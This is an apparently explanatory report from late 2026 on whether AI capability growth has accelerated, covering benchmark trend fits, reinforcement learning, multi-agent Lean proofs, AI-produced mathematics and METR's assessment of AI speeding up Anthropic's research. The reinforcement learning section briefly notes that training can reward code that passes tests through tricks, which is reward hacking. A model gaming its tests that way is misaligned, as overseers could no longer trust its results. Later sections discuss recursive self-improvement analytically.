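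| Power law | y = A + B(t + D)^P, with P above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = A + Be^(Ct) | Rises by the same factor each year |
| Hyperbola | y = A + B/(D − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later scores. It then added the next result, refitted the curve and repeated the process up to the most recent data. Its main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with four versions of the data, including one with only record-setting models and one with only the main numbered releases of three companies.

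On the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

The study could not determine the exact curve, because several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the best one. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison with one result left out at a time, the best curve often changed. Suppose one curve rises by a steady 14 points a year, while another starts at 10 points a year and speeds up by 4 points a year every year. After two years both have gained 28 points, and in between they are never more than 2 points apart. The 90% interval for a single model such as Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points either way, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart from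 two years of scores. After five years they would differ by 30 points, or six doublings of task length.

The evidence also relies heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies have targeted and where a computer can mark the answers. WeirdML V2 also tests coding, but with tight limits on attempts and tools that recent training has not focused on. Its steady trend could mean that progress has accelerated only on the kinds of task companies train for. Or the data may be too thin to show a change, since they include only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did speed up are not fully independent, because FrontierMath scores count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index.

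*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that the formula's assumptions determine how big a "point" is. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that the available benchmarks depend on the models that exist at the time, so a shared measurement artefact might explain why the ECI and METR's horizons both began rising faster in 2024. Stretching the scale could straighten a gradual bend in the trend, but it could not remove a sudden jump.

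How long a record lasts doesn't depend on the size of a point. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for as long. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at three and a half months. From o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, a new record came every seven or eight weeks on average. This supports the view that progress sped up, but companies also release models more often now, which shortens leads even if the underlying pace is the same.

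### Has the straight line held in autumn 2026?

Epoch AI drew its trend line for reasoning models from records up to June 2026 and extended it to January 2027, so it can be tested against the autumn models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the new scores in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November.

| Model | Released | Score on the line | 90% range | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 | 166, later 169 |
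| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 167.9 | 164.4–173.9 | 174 |

GPT-6 Astra's first score was almost exactly on the trend line, and its later score was above the line but well within the range. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is 6 points above the line, at the very top of the range, and the line would not have reached that score until April 2027. Adding both November scores to the 13 earlier records raises the slope from 14.2 to about 16 points a year, and Fable 5.2 is still almost 4 points above the new line.

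So the straight line has held only loosely, and its predictions have been too low. Ho and colleagues showed that a line drawn in early September 2024 would also have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call Fable's result "just one data point". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places both models at the top of the ECI, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably on or above the line as well.

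A change in scoring complicates the comparison. This autumn Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, and the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by about 1 point on average. The new method cannot use a score of exactly 100%, so it counts such a score as 99.9%. The exact figure matters on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, where a score of 99.9% taken alone would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, compared with 22 points for a score of 99%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticised the index on this point. The newest models are the most likely to be affected, because they get the most perfect scores. A gap of 6 points is probably too large for the change of method alone to explain, but the change could account for part of it.

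Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, another combined index, only partly matches the ECI. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1, although it was ahead of both on the ECI. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and trailed only Claude Fable 5.2. The same two models led the ECI that month.

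In simulations by Ho and colleagues, detecting a doubling of the pace took two to three months when all models sped up together and scores were moderately noisy. If Fable 5.2 marks the start of such a change, models released by early 2027 should also score well above the old trend line.

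## Which new techniques raised the pace, and what have they made possible?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably the main cause of the faster progress since 2024. It turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, and companies have since used it to train agents that work for hours or days. But the evidence that it is the main cause is circumstantial, and Epoch AI notes that companies also let models use more compute for each answer at about the same time.

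The benefits are easiest to judge in mathematics. In May 2026, a language model resolved a moderately famous problem for the first time. Exactly six months later, a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Suppose the training problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. Someone who forgets the overlap gets 53. One training step might go like this:

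1. The model writes eight solutions. Its output is partly random, so they differ. Two end with 47 and six with 53.
2. A program compares the final answers with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for 47 and 0 for anything else.
3. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting it from each reward gives the solution's "advantage", which is +0.75 for the two correct solutions and −0.25 for the six wrong ones.
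4. The training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the text of the correct solutions becomes slightly more probable and the text of the wrong ones slightly less.

As a formula,

change in parameters = step size × average of (A × ∇ ln P)

where P is the probability that the model writes a given solution, A is that solution's advantage, and ∇ ln P is the direction in parameter space that raises ln P fastest.

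A toy model might have a single parameter, x, and subtract the overlap with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A probability of 25% means that x is about −1.10. With a step size of 1, one training step on the eight solutions raises x by 0.19, which raises the probability to 29%. After ten such steps, it would be about 76%. Real training makes much smaller adjustments to billions of parameters, over huge numbers of problems, so it mostly strengthens habits that help with many problems, such as checking for double counting.

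The model can learn to reason without being shown how. It reaches the right answer more often when it happens to write out intermediate steps, or notices a mistake and starts again, so training makes these habits more common.

If the eight solutions are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore constantly need new problems that the current model solves only some of the time, and these become harder to write as models improve. The checking program tests only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach 47 gets the full reward. Similarly, training can reward code that passes its tests through a trick, which is one source of reward hacking.

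Reinforcement learning depends on automatic checking, and the evidence for the speed-up comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked automatically. This overlap is the best reason to link reinforcement learning to the speed-up.

### Longer thinking

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers therefore uses about a hundred times as much compute as it would for a direct answer of 100 tokens. The reasoning serves as something like scratch paper, because each new token can build on the intermediate results already written down.

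Another way to use compute is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. This only helps if something can pick out the right attempt, which a computer can do for a formal proof but not for a business plan. Nguyen and Fithian found that real attempts are far from independent, so extra attempts help less than this calculation suggests.

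Longer thinking contributes to the hardest results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in the company's large October release took about as much compute as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. But newer models also seem to get more out of each unit of thinking. Users of Claude can choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, and Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that Fable 5 on lower settings often matched or beat earlier models on their highest. This doesn't show that Fable 5 used less compute, because effort settings don't measure compute and a larger model uses more calculation for every token.

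### Agents that check their own work

An agent's scaffold carries out each command the model writes and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing the next command. For example, an agent can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The agent writes a few lines, runs the checker, reads the error messages and tries again. Reinforcement learning can treat this whole sequence as one attempt and reward the model at the end if the proof is valid.

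The feedback matters because mistakes add up over a long run. An agent that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing a run of about 69 steps. If tests and error messages let it catch and repair nine mistakes out of ten, that length grows to about 690 steps. A moderate improvement in noticing errors could therefore greatly lengthen the tasks that agents complete. The steady trend on WeirdML V2, which allows no outside tools, fits this explanation, though the evidence from that test is thin.

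### Dividing a job among many agents

By February 2026, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code supported teams of agents, in which a lead agent assigns research, debugging and building to others that work in parallel (Osmani, *Claude Code Swarms*, 2026). The main difficulty is coordinating the agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can use each other like tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy.

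The best-documented success is the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, so the agents had to translate a known argument into Lean, filling in every step that human readers take for granted. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had begun a multi-year community project to do the same. His blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), confirms that Anthropic finished first, and that the theorem was the last left on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges.

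Claude's early attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, according to Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Anthropic solved this by moving the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it was split into. Any agent could split a statement further or look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement had its own file, so agents didn't overwrite each other's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in the resulting proof.

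In November Anthropic repeated the exercise without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, each on its own virtual machine, claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. Martin gives the November token count and proof length as fractions of September's, so those two entries are calculated from the September figures.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
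|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The agents in the second run had a newer model and an easier job, because Anthropic gave them an outline of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the September team had already proved. Even so, more than ten times as many agents finished only nine times faster. The 30 hours that Anthropic advertised for this proof amount to 28,700 agent-hours, or more than three years of work for a single agent. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the tokens that the team wrote would cost about $80,000, plus the cost of the text it read.

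### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In a simple version, the teacher solves a large number of problems, a program discards the wrong solutions, and the student learns to predict the remaining solutions token by token, as in pre-training. A company that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which gives the student more information than the single token the teacher chose.

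The method takes little compute because the student doesn't have to discover good solutions itself. If a small model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 attempts to get one success it can reinforce. A teacher that solves the problem half the time produces a correct solution in about two attempts.

Distillation mostly transfers existing ability to cheaper models, so it does little to explain faster progress at the frontier and more to explain how quickly other models catch up. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Better data and training methods would also shorten that delay, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of distillation.

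### How much of the speed-up is just more compute?

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, according to the estimate Genewein and colleagues use. Epoch AI published new figures for spending and hardware in November 2026. The doubling times are calculated from the yearly factors.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
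| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Capacity of AI chips for running agents | 4.6× | 5.5 months |

The last row is higher than the one above it because Epoch AI's new index counts a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its raw speed, all of which matter for running a model.

Steady growth in compute can sustain progress, but compute alone can speed progress up only if it grows faster. In 2024, the rise in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a factor of 1.87. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, and compute had been growing fourfold a year before then, it would have had to grow by 4^1.87, or about 13-fold, a year for compute alone to explain the new pace. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending, combined with the yearly 1.5-fold gain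 in calculation per dollar, comes to about sixfold growth in compute. The same calculation gives 4.5-fold for OpenAI.

This rough calculation suggests that better techniques account for much of the speed-up, though the spending figures include the cost of serving customers. But these techniques are themselves ways of using compute, both to train models and to run them.

### Was reinforcement learning a one-off boost?

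The January forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 rests on an argument about shares of compute. Here is an invented example in which total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it:

| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share | Growth of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% | |
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 7.5% | 30× |
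| 2 | 1,600 | 900 | 56% | 30× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 3,600 | 56% | 4× |

The fast growth lasts two years, until little compute is left to divert from other uses. Models keep the ability they have gained, but progress returns to its earlier pace.

Longer thinking has a similar limit. Going from one minute to three hours per problem multiplies the thinking time by 180. Another 180-fold increase would take more than three weeks per problem, unless many agents can share the work.

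The forecast slowdown had not appeared by late November 2026. METR's time horizons were still growing at close to the fast pace of 2024 and 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

It is also weak evidence about whether the argument is right. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or its contribution may have levelled off while another technique took over. The second explanation would fit the pattern of successive S-curves that Ge and colleagues describe. Teams of agents are a plausible candidate for the newer technique, since they became a standard product feature only in 2026. Test scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show how a company divided its compute.

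### Mathematics that a computer can check

Mathematics is an unusually good test of the new techniques because a computer can check a formal proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the current run of results to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid motion. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and drew on earlier human research.

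The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function. For large enough values of s, this is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and mathematicians extend it to almost all complex numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from a well-understood set, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single vertical line, where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the number of primes follows a smooth formula.

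Earlier in 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. Claude failed, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that the result showed AI could do "interesting mathematical research", not just solve problems people give it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released a full proof in 17 million lines of Lean.

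A computer-checked proof can still go wrong if it proves a slightly different statement, relies on a hidden assumption or exploits a bug in the checker. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled these out within a day:

- The statement came from Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
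- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted that export. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026) adds in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes. By contrast, mathematicians were still reading Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, when Williams wrote on 24 November, months after Masullo had shared it with colleagues.

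Checking a proof is much faster than understanding it. Williams thought the proof was too long and rough to tell whether it contained the new ideas mathematicians hoped for. A version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on 25 November and should be easier to study. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both versions.

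OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of breadth. An unreleased model produced the 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so they involved far less human guidance than the September proof of Fermat's theorem. OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing on roughly 9% of them. The share it solved outright is lower, because some of these results are partial progress.

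OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. That is 0.4% of the total, but it counts only problems found within a day. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The roughly 400 others depend on human readers to find mistakes.

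These results don't give a growth rate, because famous problems have no common scale of difficulty and companies put more compute and staff into mathematics as the year went on. They do make it hard to argue that the gains on mathematics benchmarks came only from practising for tests, since nobody had answers to these problems for a model to memorise. Williams cautions that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

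### The falling price of a given score

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $300 per thousand questions. Less than 18 months later, it cost 40 cents. That 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the overall estimate.

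How fast the cost falls depends heavily on the test, even within one subject. *The Price of Progress* cites a 3.23-fold yearly fall in the cost of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. On MATH 500, an easier set of competition problems, the cost fell 24.5-fold a year.

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this. If calculation per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, other changes must account for a further factor of almost nine to reach 13. Distillation and better training let smaller models match the scores of larger ones, companies run their models more efficiently, and competition can cut profit margins. Lower prices also make recently expensive abilities available to people who want to misuse them.

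The best results remain expensive because companies and their customers use cheaper computation to attempt harder tasks. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the $80,000 of output from the 1,000-agent Fermat run would cost about $6,000 after one year and $500 after two. But Epoch AI measured that trend on benchmark questions, and the cost of long projects by teams of agents may follow a different trend.

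## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is very probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's best estimate is that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the increase comes from AI. The exact factor is uncertain, and much of the evidence is secret. It is less clear whether the speed-up will feed on itself, in a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. If that loop became strong enough to keep accelerating until AI far surpassed people, they would call it an intelligence explosion.

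### What METR found at Anthropic

A small METR team, equivalent to two to three full-time employees, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models.

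In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and results that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to the assessment, as quoted by Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

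A steady rise on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in task length, so a rise twice as fast halves the time task length takes to double, for example from four months to two. METR's time horizons for public models show no such halving, since the doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months. That is a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

### How firm is the factor of two?

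The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The interval doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index.

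The estimate depends heavily on those assumptions. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This kind of index measures the gap between two models by the tasks that only the better one can do. If many hard tasks are similarly difficult, a small improvement lets a model solve many of them at once and can look like a large one.

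Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case. METR placed them on the same timeline as public models by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to explain the data as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The public models alone could be read as showing that jump and an otherwise unchanged pace.

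*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested another explanation for the jump. Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with more compute than its usual trend would predict, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. METR saw the compute data and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

When METR included models from all developers, the factor dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so its scores track real ability more closely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the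 newest scores are the least reliable because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

So the AECI alone is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on a doubling partly because of other evidence, most of which Anthropic did not let it publish.

### Why METR credits AI with most of the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, based partly on ruling out other causes. Training compute, for example, had not grown faster than before. Other changes unrelated to AI assistance probably mattered a lot when the pace first picked up in late 2025, but METR thinks they explain much less of why it was still high in October 2026.

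The interviews show how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

Anthropic's own figures also show AI doing much of the technical work. In its August risk report, the company said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also regularly tests how much each new model can speed up a piece of training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. It stresses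 that nobody has audited these numbers. Anthropic's figures measure engineering rather than the choice of what to build. METR found that AI working without people was not yet producing major advances in the core of model training, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

The 80% applies to the increase in pace, not to the total pace. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

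### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

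Readers can therefore check the AECI argument, at least in outline, but they must trust METR that the rest supports a factor of two. They must also trust METR on the 80% and on its finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Publishing all the hidden evidence would not necessarily turn "about two" into a precise number. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

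METR's independence has limits as well. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

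Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic was then about to sell shares to the public. A finding of rapid acceleration might have attracted investors but also alarmed regulators, so it isn't obvious which finding would have suited the company best.

### What Anthropic had told the public in August

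Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 rated the danger from automated research "low" and said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in the rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

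The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

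METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated how much AI research was already accelerating. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. The February report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no".

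Part of the August disagreement arises because Anthropic's public statement and its Responsible Scaling Policy use different measures. The statement was about how much faster Anthropic's research is with AI than the same research would be without it. By the calculation above, that factor could be 1.7 even when the overall pace has doubled. The policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic's models need as they become more capable, uses the overall pace. Its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI automation is the reason. A company could therefore truthfully report an AI speedup below two and still meet that threshold.

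Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in late September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. By early November, it was warning in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by considerably more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a three-step calculation to estimate that speedup at about tenfold. She took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

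Cotra notes that researchers supply only part of the progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale their contributions add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If the total doubles from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two units to compute's one, the factor would be 2.5. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

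Next, researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, then

speed of software research = √(labour × experiment compute)

With compute unchanged, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour, because √9 = 3. In general, a speed-up of s takes s² times the labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. At three times the old speed, researchers make a year's worth of improvements in four months, and the next ones take more work. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's help must keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed after several months of fast progress is about 10, but calls the figure very uncertain.

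A tenfold uplift in this sense is like giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Having ten times the staff would not have the same effect, because people slow each other down.

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies her method to METR's range, on the assumption that software and training compute contributed equally in the past. It counts only the 80% that METR attributes to AI and leaves out the adjustment for ideas becoming harder to find.

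| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace due to AI alone | Speed-up of software research | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.24× | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 1.4× | 1.32× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
| 2× | 1.8× | 2.6× | 6.8× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.2× | 18× |

Self-reports seem to support the high figures. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put the average speed-up from the best internal model at about 12-fold. METR treats this as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji and judged only their own work. In a broader survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. If the same ratio holds for Anthropic's staff, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean a roughly 6- to 8-fold gain in value.

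Code output points to a lower figure, at least for the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, each contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, asked what an eightfold gain in coding would imply for research as a whole. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI and nothing else got faster, a standard economic model gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

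Kwa's result stays near 2.8 however easily code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will have shifted time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code then means that coding became more than 20 times faster, which frees up time for everything else. If code replaces other work easily, researchers will have shifted time towards it, so the speed-up per hour of coding must be smaller.

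The quality of the code matters more. If AI writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the uplift drops to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though colleagues at METR disagree.

An uplift of 2.5 fits the table's 1.4 row much better than its row for a doubling. Cotra could still be right, because Kwa's figure covers only help with coding, and Anthropic's internal models improved between spring and October. But the comparison puts tenfold in the upper part of a wide range, and the tenfold figure depends on METR's factor of two being right.

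### Can the improvement feed itself?

People have drawn two conclusions from the assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the evidence strong for the first, that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and several forecasters have since moved their predicted dates earlier. He finds only moderate support for the second, that progress will keep accelerating after that, even with a fixed amount of compute.

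His argument divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. More capable models supply more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

The feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research accelerates only if each gain leads to a larger one in the next round. Suppose AI's help raises a model's score by 10 points. If that gain leads to another 8 points in the next round, then 6.4, and so on, the effect fades and the total gain approaches 50 points. If it leads to another 12 points, then 14.4, and so on, the gains keep growing.

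Davidson finds stage 1 much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. Stage 2 looks somewhat stronger. Extra labour has roughly doubled progress without a shortage of compute, though one could still come later. He changes his view of stage 3 only slightly. Some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came because improvements took less effort to find than expected.

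The evidence is hard to dismiss altogether because the stages are linked. Someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up must explain it some other way, and if research effort did not grow much, that effort must have become more productive. That strengthens the case for stage 3 instead of stage 1. But this argument works only for people who accept that progress has sped up, and at the low end of METR's range there is little speed-up to explain.

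Even if AI progress reinforces itself, it need not lead to hyperbolic growth, in which capability would become infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, and identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if the nth doubling of capability takes 12/n months, the first takes 12 months and the next four take 6, 4, 3 and 2.4. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but the total time still grows without limit, so capability remains finite at every date.

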